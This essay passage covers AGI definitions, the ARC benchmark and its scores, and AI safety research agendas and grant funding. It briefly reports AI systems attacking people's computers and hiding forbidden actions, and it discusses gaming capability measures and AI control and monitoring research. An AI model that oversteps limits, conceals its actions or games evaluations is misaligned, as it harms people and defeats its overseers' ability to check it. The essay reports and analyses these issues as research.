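Anyone can test a system on the listed tasks and publish an estimate. Because there is no fixed set of questions, the score is harder to game than an ordinary benchmark score, but two graders can disagree.

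The choice to add the ten scores is questionable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, because a single zero makes the product zero. Neither 57% nor zero is obviously the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the scores. They admit that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

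In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor to the levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten abilities, but its ten include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking. A large sample of adults would take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions, and the AI would get a percentile for each ability rather than one combined score. The tests would be private, and outsiders would check them.

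Many of these tests did not exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind was offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps, including learning. So a leading laboratory had a detailed account of what AGI involves but lacked adequate tests for half of it.

The two Google DeepMind proposals appeared less than three years apart and share three authors, but they define "human-level" by comparing AI with different people. The levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. A program that translated English into Hungarian better than 40% of translators would fall short of Competent on the first standard but beat nearly everyone in a general sample. The difference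 should matter less in practice, because the newer tests are meant to isolate basic abilities rather than trained skills.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" isn't a coherent property, because people differ enormously and there is no standard set of tasks or standard way to combine the results. Burnell and colleagues can answer much of this objection by specifying the sample of people and the tasks. They can't show that their choices are the correct ones, but neither can the designers of most practical measures, including the share of words a speech recognition program gets right.

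A more serious difficulty is that precise definitions can still conflict. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only one family supported the claim. Three did not, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so somebody else might get different results. But better evidence about the systems alone probably would not remove the disagreement, since the families measure different things.

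People who agree on a definition of AGI do not necessarily want to build what it describes. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and on the day it came out he published a newspaper essay arguing that AGI may be the wrong goal for now and that companies should build specialized tools for science, medicine and education. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he explains that he signed the definition because he wanted a clearer account of what a flexible mind is, although he was not committed to its details.

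### The case against one goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make the fullest case against a single goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call the first trap the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same term assume they want the same thing and so never discuss what they want. They quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's remark that "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". A funder who hears from a company, a cognitive scientist and a safety researcher that AGI deserves more money may think the field is united, although each of the three would spend the money on different problems.

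Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should bring their disagreement about AGI into the open rather than make everyone accept one meaning. They compare AGI to privacy and fairness, which people also define in conflicting ways. Disputes about privacy are useful because they let the idea adapt to new technology. Computer scientists have several mathematical definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied at once, and choosing between them means choosing between values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see disagreement about AGI as a sign of conflicting values too.

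The argument is convincing about the danger but less so about how common it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of careless uses of "AGI" but don't count how many researchers are misled. Adams and colleagues avoided the trap by stating plainly that they had no agreed definition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding it too.

The trap most relevant to money is the goal lottery, in which luck, circumstances or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal with too little scientific, technical or social merit. One example is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. It resembles Nilsson's test but, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, does not explicitly require generality. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had gone further and agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems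 could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Though convenient for a company, this is a poor scientific goal. As Marcus objects, Apple has earned hundreds of billions of dollars from the iPhone, which nobody calls an AGI.

Their other examples are the long neglect of neural networks, the rush into expert systems, and the luck that graphics chips suited deep learning. These are weaker because they concern approaches rather than goals. Rosenblatt and Minsky, for example, both wanted an intelligent machine but disagreed about how to build one. This history is a good reason to fund several approaches, but it is weak evidence about whether a field should have several goals.

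A goal can also be good even if it arose by luck. DARPA's speech contests began because a manager with a small budget wanted to know what the agency was getting for its money, and they led to great progress. A critic who claims that a field has fallen into the goal lottery has to show that its goal lacks merit, not just who profits from it.

The other four traps need less space:

- *Supercharging bad science.* Vague terms let researchers claim more than they have tested. One team said its model showed signs of imagination because it could link particular objects to a wider visual context.
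- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present a choice of values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which averages how much reward a system earns across all computable environments.
- *Generality debt.* Researchers use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised for every purpose has none.
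- *Normalized exclusion.* People whom AI affects have no say in its goals, and developers miss problems as a result. Image recognition systems were still mislabeling Black people as gorillas more than eight years after the first reports.

Legg and Hutter's formula includes a value judgment because it weights each environment by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. A home with a toddler would take a very long program to describe, so the ability to look after the child would add almost nothing to a system's score. Someone who wants a robot nurse has no reason to accept that weighting, although there are mathematical reasons to prefer simple environments.

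### Would better definitions be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in very specific terms and pursue many goals by many routes, with computing power divided more evenly among them. They also recommend giving more people a part in choosing the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data.

They accept that a strong consensus can sometimes be crucial, as in coordinating a response to climate change, but think researchers should not start by assuming they need one. They also take seriously the reply that AGI would be a good goal with a better definition. They call the roadmap and the levels thoughtful attempts to define it, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

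They reject this reply for three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the term is so hyped that even a careful definition would not stop people from projecting their hopes and fears onto it. Third, if AI researchers want an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

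The last reason is surprising, because that goal is at least as vague as AGI. A company that sells chatbots to teenagers and a parent who wants those chatbots banned could both sincerely endorse it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope that democratic procedures could settle what counts as a benefit. Perhaps they could, but people could use the same procedures to settle what they want from AGI.

The point about hype is stronger. The newer definitions are much more exact than the old ones, but they constrain only people who choose to use them, so OpenAI's leaders could still announce an AGI era in September 2026 without any system passing an agreed test. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests treating AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the "winning" company can declare.

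Other recent papers disagree in similar ways, though they may not be responding to this dispute. Burnell and colleagues still want a better measure of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a goal modeled on humans is too narrow, since human abilities are only a small part of what AI could do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature under any definition.

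Pursuing many goals can leave each with too few researchers, a drawback that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hardly discuss. They cite research on the benefits of diversity, but in Kitcher's model, which gives one of the clearest reasons for dividing a field, everyone works on the same problem. If twenty researchers split evenly between four goals and each goal needs at least fifteen people, they will achieve none of them. Some goals may therefore need more people than an even division would give them, though this is not a reason to put everyone on AGI.

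### Does the argument count against a list of problems?

Most of the argument against AGI as a goal does not apply to a list of specific problems. A good list avoids the illusion of consensus, because two people who read "the system forgets what it learned yesterday" will have roughly the same thing in mind. With such a list, experimenters have a definite claim to test and must say which kind of generality they want. Specific problems also satisfy the first recommendation.

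A list can still fall into the other three traps. A company might fill it with problems whose solutions it can sell. Its writers might present their own values as technical priorities, or exclude the people the results would affect. US particle physicists reduce these risks by letting anyone propose ideas before the P5 panel meets, although most of the panelists who make the final choices are physicists.

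The second recommendation is harder to reconcile with a list of priority problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to a "small set of goals" as well as to a single one, so they would presumably object to a short official ranking that decided most of the funding. But researchers with different goals can share a problem. Someone building a medical tool and someone studying minds in general might both need a system that remembers what it has learned. They could agree that memory is a priority for different reasons, much as physicists who disagreed about naturalness could support the same P5 list.

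Wang and colleagues' objection would apply even to a long and inclusive list. If the main features of intelligence have to come from one design, researchers who follow a list that divides them up will work on parts that cannot succeed separately. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are some evidence against this, because some abilities can evidently improve a great deal without the others. Between the two models, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and the score for hearing from 0 to 6, while the score for storing memories did not change.

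But a model may score higher by working around a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that users make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to hold in working memory. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A list that included only "hold more text in working memory" would reward the workaround. "Remember what happened last month without being told again" would be closer to the real problem and would leave researchers free to disagree about whether the solution is a separate memory system or a different kind of mind.

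## Lists of missing abilities and the ARC benchmark

Many people in AI have written lists of what current systems still can't do. Lists from 2017, 2025 and 2026 have three problems in common, although their authors favor different solutions. The AI researcher François Chollet chose one problem, the ability to deal with something new. He built the ARC benchmark to test for it and later helped attach a prize to the benchmark.

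### Three lists

Marek Rosa, a video-game developer, founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. Two years later, Rosa and Feyereisl complained in *Consolidating the Search for General AI* that narrow specialization was holding AI research back. They proposed a roadmap of skills, an institute to compare it with other people's roadmaps, and a competition with a prize of millions of dollars.

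In February 2017 GoodAI published *Unsolved Problems in AI* (Andersson, 2017), an overview of the field's greatest challenges, and opened its competition, the General AI Challenge. The first round was about a problem the company called gradual learning. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) divided this problem into three requirements. An agent had to use what it had already learned, adapt quickly to unfamiliar problems, and avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

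The table compares these requirements with Bouchard's six problems and the seven that Boris Kriuk lists in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*.

| Problem | GoodAI, 2017 | Bouchard, 2025 | Kriuk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Fast adaptation to unseen problems | Data efficiency | Learning from limited data |
| Generalization | Using earlier knowledge on new problems | Generalization | Generalization beyond the training data |
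| Continual learning | Avoiding catastrophic forgetting | Continual learning | Continual learning without forgetting |
| On one list only | | Hierarchical planning, learning from video, reliability | Combining concepts, knowing what one knows, inferring goals, adapting without human help |

The overlap is some evidence that the three problems matter. But all three lists describe the weaknesses of neural networks, which need many examples and tend to forget. Someone writing in 1985, when most AI programs followed hand-written rules, would probably have produced a different list.

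Researchers can also use similar wording for different aims. After the first round, GoodAI's *Gradual learning* announced that agents would get more time on each exercise, because learning from limited data "was not the point of the challenge". Kriuk and Bouchard both treat learning from limited data as a problem in its own right.

Kriuk argues that most of the seven problems arise because current systems adapt only when a person retrains, adjusts or re-prompts them. If that is right, adapting without human help is a central problem. Kriuk proposes to measure it with an "adaptivity index", the share of a system's settings that it chooses for itself, weighted by importance. A system that chooses one of its three equally important settings has an index of 1/3. If one of the other two settings is counted as five separate ones of equal weight, the index falls to 1/7. Kriuk accepts that the result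 depends on which settings people count, and recommends the index mainly for comparing systems. The book contains no experiments, so it is unclear whether raising the index would reduce forgetting or improve generalization.

### Could anyone declare these problems solved?

In 1988 Raj Reddy, then president of the main American society for AI researchers, set the field several challenges for the next thirty years. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, graded the results. A world champion chess machine was complete within a decade, and a telephone that translates was "mostly done". Mani reported only "moderate amounts of progress" on "self-organizing systems", which were supposed to learn by reading and watching. The chess challenge was more precise than that one, but it was also easier, so precision doesn't explain the whole difference in progress.

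Putting a number on a challenge does not always make it precise enough. Reddy wanted accident-avoiding cars to cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90%. Mani found that American deaths per mile fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, but airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving contributed to the fall.

The three shared problems look more like self-organizing systems than like chess. For generalization, ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, is close to Bouchard's example of an Atari game that a program had not been trained on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up adapted to it, completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The problem is nearly solved by Bouchard's example, but a robot also has to generalize to make coffee in a strange kitchen. That coffee test is still unticked in *Road to AGI*,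 maraoz's personal checklist of milestones, which was updated in November 2026.

Whether AI can learn from little data depends on what counts as data. Astra needed few moves to learn a new game, but only after training on a vast amount of text. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving, with the driving company Waymo, whose AI has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. People are still far ahead if training counts, but an LLM can sometimes learn faster than a person if only experience of the new task does.

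Continual learning is harder to judge. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but it can write notes and read them later. Feyereisl and colleagues offered a testable definition. If a new agent needs 10,000 steps to solve task 3, and an agent that has already learned tasks 1 and 2 needs only 4,000, that is evidence of gradual learning. If the experienced agent then returns to task 2, it must not need more than *c* times as many steps as it did before it learned task 3. They let *c* vary between agents, so an agent that had forgotten nearly everything could pass with a large enough *c*. An LLM with good notes might also pass, though people who think learning has to change the network would not accept this as a solution.

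GoodAI's contest avoided such disputes by using a secret set of tasks that an agent either completed or didn't. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but GoodAI received only 13 submissions, eight of them working agents. The best agent completed nearly 25% of the tasks, and some agents spent their whole 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI named no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists. The full prize fund was $50,000, far less than the millions that Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed.

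The company's later priorities were less open to rival approaches. GoodAI (2021) listed learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-endedness (an agent setting its own goals without limit) and generalization. The company also gave grants to outside researchers, but for work that fitted the principles of Badger, its own design for a system made of many small modules. A company can reasonably spend its money this way, but the grants show how a list that is neutral between approaches can steer money to one of them.

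### How ARC works

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. His test for this is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of small visual puzzles.

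Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, a "before" and an "after" that follow the same rule. In one puzzle, the "before" grid has green lines on a black background, and in the "after" grid every area the lines completely enclose is yellow. The solver gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" with every square correct. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. The hidden puzzles have different rules from the public ones, so memorizing the public ones doesn't help much.

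The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which people without training could solve all of them. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

With ARC, Chollet turned "generalization" into tasks with right answers, but he had to leave a lot out. A high score on ARC's grid puzzles is weak evidence that a system can learn a job over several months.

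In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest based on the test. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the contest, offered $2 million in 2026. Its stated aims include getting more researchers to explore new ideas and making their solutions public.

### The scores

AI systems improved on both tests very quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the standard set-up, except for the prize entry.

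| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest | Best prize entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest | Best prize entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
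| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 contest | Best prize entry | 72.56% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). The GPT-6 Astra score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which puts the cost of the run at $26,000. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The March scores are from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the 2026 contest results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

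Companies have disagreed about how to run the newer test. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between actions and summarize older material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so the set-up determined which company was ahead. The same happened in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapted set-up but was behind Fable 5.2 with the standard one. This problem is more serious than the one Recht and his colleagues found with ImageNet, because the ranking changed as well as the scores.

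Chollet responded by allowing general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report them along with the cost, and banning tools designed for the benchmark. The rule is sensible, but the result then measures a model together with its surrounding software. Readers comparing approaches to intelligence may find it hard to separate the model's contribution from the software's.

### Did the prize bring in new ideas?

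Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so researchers can't simply use the companies' largest LLMs. The best entry of 2025 cost only 20 cents per task. That year 1,455 teams entered, about as many as in 2024, but ARC Prize received 90 papers, up from 47.

ARC Prize gave that year's first prize for a paper to *Less is More*, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. The paper describes a network that repeatedly revises its own answer and has only 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a large LLM. The network scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which was higher than several far larger models at the time. It would not have won a prize in a contest that rewarded only the highest score.

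In 2026 four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the grand prize threshold, which nobody had reached the year before. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each task while solving it. Other winners used more mainstream methods. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a small, freely available LLM that plays by writing and running code. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 part of the contest.

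The prize therefore seems to have encouraged new ways of using neural networks, including LLMs, more than it produced an alternative to them. The companies' large models still have the highest scores on both tests, but they were tested on different hidden tasks from the prize entries, so small differences in score mean little. It is also hard to know how many entrants would have worked on similar ideas without the money.

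This record bears on Chollet's claim, made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, that OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that the excitement over LLMs had drawn attention and money away from everything else. Within two and a half years, models descended from those LLMs scored nearly perfectly on a harder version of the test he had designed to expose LLMs' weaknesses.

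That makes the claim less plausible but does not refute it. Companies now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to teach models to reason at length, so the newer models differ from the 2024 ones in more than size. Somebody who shares Chollet's view could say that this was the missing idea and that researchers would have found it sooner in a more varied field. The complaint about secrecy is also separate from whether LLMs work. The figure of five to ten years was always a guess, because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI.

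### Doubts about scaling, and money for alternatives

Others shared Chollet's doubts. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report from the society Reddy once led, included a survey with 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. The survey reflects views in early 2025, before any of the scores in the table. Companies have since changed how they train models as well as making them larger, so later progress doesn't show that the majority was wrong about scaling alone. But the survey is poor evidence about what the current mix of methods can do.

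A consensus among researchers may have little effect on spending. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents doubted that scaling would be enough, but the largest companies continued to spend most of their money on it.

Some money has since gone to people who want to try other approaches. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models, systems that learn how the world works by observing it and can predict the effects of actions. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description that leaves out unimportant detail, whereas an LLM predicts the next word and a typical video generator predicts pixels. A robot using one version of JEPA followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Transformer describes other start-ups that are pursuing reinforcement learning with much less human-made data.

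These investments total billions of dollars, far less than the trillions that Musser says the term "AGI" has steered. This gap doesn't prove that the alternatives need more money, since even in Kitcher's model a less promising approach should often get only a minority of the effort. Google DeepMind also announced at the beginning of 2025 that it would build large world models, so the alternatives aren't confined to start-ups.

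LeCun and the companies that build LLMs disagree about the approach but much less about the problems. Transformer describes the "holy grail" for AI researchers as a system that can learn from experience and doesn't need much of it. That combines two of the three problems on which GoodAI, Bouchard and Kriuk agreed. Agreement on the problems evidently hasn't led everyone to the same approach, and it was the success of LLMs that attracted most of the money.

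### A shared measure for slowing down

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two suggested perplexity as the common measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

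Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

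The measure has a clear advantage over ARC because laboratories could go on using the same scale. Chollet and his colleagues have had to replace their test as models approached 100%, but text never becomes completely predictable. Laboratories could also use the measure without agreeing on what AGI is.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

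The last objection follows from how companies train LLMs. They first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. This second stage can make a model much better at writing software or playing an unfamiliar game without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the agreed limit could keep making its models more capable by expanding the second stage. Agreeing on a measure would then steer the whole industry toward an approach that nobody had chosen for its safety.

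Every team in DARPA's speech contests wanted the best score it could get, but a company close to a limit would want to game the test so that its model looked worse. A limit based on tasks such as ARC-AGI-3 would reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but companies would have a reason to argue for whichever set-up gave them the lower score.

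## Problem lists and grant money in AI safety

Safety researchers were arguing about priorities before they had much money to divide. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2012 he asked Pei Wang, who was building the AGI system NARS, whether safety research should come first. Wang thought that nobody yet knew enough about AGI to make it safe. Anyone who writes a list of safety problems for a funder takes a side in this dispute, because listing a problem implies that people can usefully work on it now.

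### The disagreement in 2012

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended speeding up AI safety research and slowing down AI capabilities research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang objected that they had the wrong kind of machine in mind. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, whatever the goals were, while Wang defined it as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Wang thought only actual AI research could show which kind of system was possible. If intelligence is adaptive, he argued, a system's behavior depends mainly on its education, and designers can no more guarantee a safe AI than parents can guarantee a safe baby.

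Muehlhauser replied that his definition covered adaptive systems too. A system might change its methods as it learned, but it would have reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. He imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish the video game Super Mario Bros. within 30 minutes. People could be fairly confident that it would succeed, but nobody knew how to tell such a machine to do what people actually want. Philosophers and AI researchers could start on that problem without an AGI.

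Wang could not see what safety work could be done without "baby AGIs" to study. Bieger, Wang and a third researcher developed this idea in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). A new AGI would start with little knowledge and few resources, so researchers could observe it in a laboratory and control its upbringing.

Muehlhauser and Wang also disagreed about slowing down research. Wang thought nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that safety would come from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify making bird flu deadlier in order to study it. They ended the exchange after thirteen days without agreeing.

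Wang was largely right about method. Researchers now learn much of what they know about AI safety from experiments on working models, which didn't exist in 2012. But Wang also warned against banning research because of "imaginary risks", and milder versions of those risks have since become real. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anyone who waited for a working AGI before studying safety would have started too late to help with these incidents.

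### Concepts first or experiments first?

MIRI's researchers argued that the field lacked basic concepts, and that experiments could not make up for this. They used chess as one analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he had no idea how a real chess machine could work. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly, given unlimited computing power, by searching a tree of possible moves. Engineers took decades more to build a computer that beat the world champion, but they knew what they were trying to approximate. MIRI thought AGI researchers were closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's.

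Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made a similar argument in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). Its characters live in a world with powerful aircraft but without Newton's mechanics, and they want to send a rocket to the Moon. They begin by asking how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth without landing. They don't intend to use a cannon, but the answer, about 7.9 kilometers per second ignoring air resistance, depends on ideas they would also need to aim a rocket. Someone who tried to reach the Moon by building bigger engines and pointing them upward would miss.

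Critics drew the opposite lesson from aviation. Physicists had known the laws of mechanics for two centuries before anyone built a working airplane, but airflow and the strength of materials were too complicated to predict from those laws alone, so the Wright brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel. MIRI's researchers accepted that engineers need experiments both before a theory, to find out which questions to ask, and after it. But they doubted that the AI systems of the mid-2010s were similar enough to AGI for experiments on them to be relevant.

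This narrower disagreement was factual, and LLMs have mostly settled it against MIRI. The methods of the 2010s led to the most general systems anyone has built, and people with experience in neural networks were better prepared to study them. There is still a case for conceptual work, since researchers can't yet say precisely what it would mean for a model to want what its users want. But MIRI now puts much of its effort into campaigning. In September 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it was looking for 100,000 people to commit to a march on Washington.

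### AI2050's ten hard problems

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt have committed $125 million over five years to a program called AI2050, which is now part of their organization Schmidt Sciences. The program began with the question of which problems people would have to solve for AI to turn out hugely beneficial by 2050.

James Manyika, who chairs the program with Eric Schmidt, compiled ten answers from earlier research and conversations with experts. The first problem in his *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* is to overcome the scientific limits of current AI, including weak generalization and causal reasoning, on the way to AGI. The third is safety, control and alignment. Others concern jobs, access to AI and competition between countries. The tenth is what it means to be human once machines have made work unnecessary, a question the economist John Maynard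 Keynes called humanity's permanent problem.

AI2050 spends much of its money on fellowships for researchers who work on one or more of the ten problems. The list restricts these grants only loosely, since a computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher could all find a heading that suits what they already do. The program must therefore choose fellows mostly by judging the applicants themselves, and its stated purpose is to "support exceptional people". ARPA also funded AI largely by choosing people in the 1960s, without a list of problems.

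It is also hard to tell when one of the ten problems has been solved. Manyika defines "solve" to include making dramatic advances, or enough progress to stay well ahead of a challenge as AI changes. This definition suits problems like misinformation, which will never go away completely, but it gives a funder no point at which to stop and no way to learn that a problem was badly chosen.

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues tried to make the list more useful to researchers. For each problem, they reviewed important work from 2017 to 2022 and described the kinds of research needed in the coming decades. They also considered whether the ten were "wicked problems", which are so tangled and poorly defined that nobody can fully solve them. They concluded that people could hope to partly solve more precisely defined versions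 of the problems.

Their review also shows how quickly an agenda can become outdated. The paper appeared in 2024 but covered literature only up to January 2023, before the release of GPT-4. Leech and colleagues expected many of their specific claims about AI's limitations to be invalid within a year or two. Some have lasted longer. For example, they wrote that most systems lacked continual learning, and in 2025 GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories. The program's own list dates from June 2023, although Manyika planned to revise it as AI advanced. Its headings have stayed true because they are vague, which also makes them not very informative.

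### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. They included staff of the leading American AI companies and researchers from Chinese universities. The organizers wrote a draft that built on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Yoshua Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. They revised the draft in response to participants' comments and published it in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

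The document sorts research into three areas:

- assessment, which means measuring and forecasting the risks of an AI system;
- development, which means building systems that are trustworthy to begin with;
- control, which means monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

Each area is meant to catch failures in the others. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless can still support work on control, and those who expect alignment to succeed can treat control as insurance. The document is also meant to identify research that rival companies and countries would want to share because they all gain from it.

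Getting Chinese and American researchers to endorse one list was a considerable achievement, but the list came with no budget, so nobody at the conference had to give up a grant. The P5 panel in particle physics, by contrast, had to turn projects down.

There is little sign that the Singapore consensus affected funding. The UK government opened a fund for alignment research less than three months later, and the fund's two goals resemble the consensus's areas of development and control. But many funders and companies were already interested in both. In its introduction for applicants, the fund recommended problem lists by other organizations but did not mention the consensus. The conference may have influenced officials in less visible ways, or they may already have agreed with its conclusions.

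### From a list to 60 grants

The Alignment Project shows more clearly how a problem list leads to grants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, launched it on July 30, 2025, with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Researchers could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million and for free computing power.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges, which are to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. It then lists questions by discipline, roughly from theory to experiment, so that a cryptographer or an economist can go straight to the relevant part. UK AISI warned applicants that it had described some subjects in more detail mainly because its own staff or collaborators had worked on them, and that the extra detail did not reflect their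 importance. It also accepted projects not on the list.

The warning was honest, but detail probably still helped some applicants. Applicants can see what the funder wants when their subject is listed with sub-problems and recent papers, but they have to guess when it gets only a short paragraph.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted teams had about four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 winners, about one applicant in thirteen. New contributions had raised the fund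 to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

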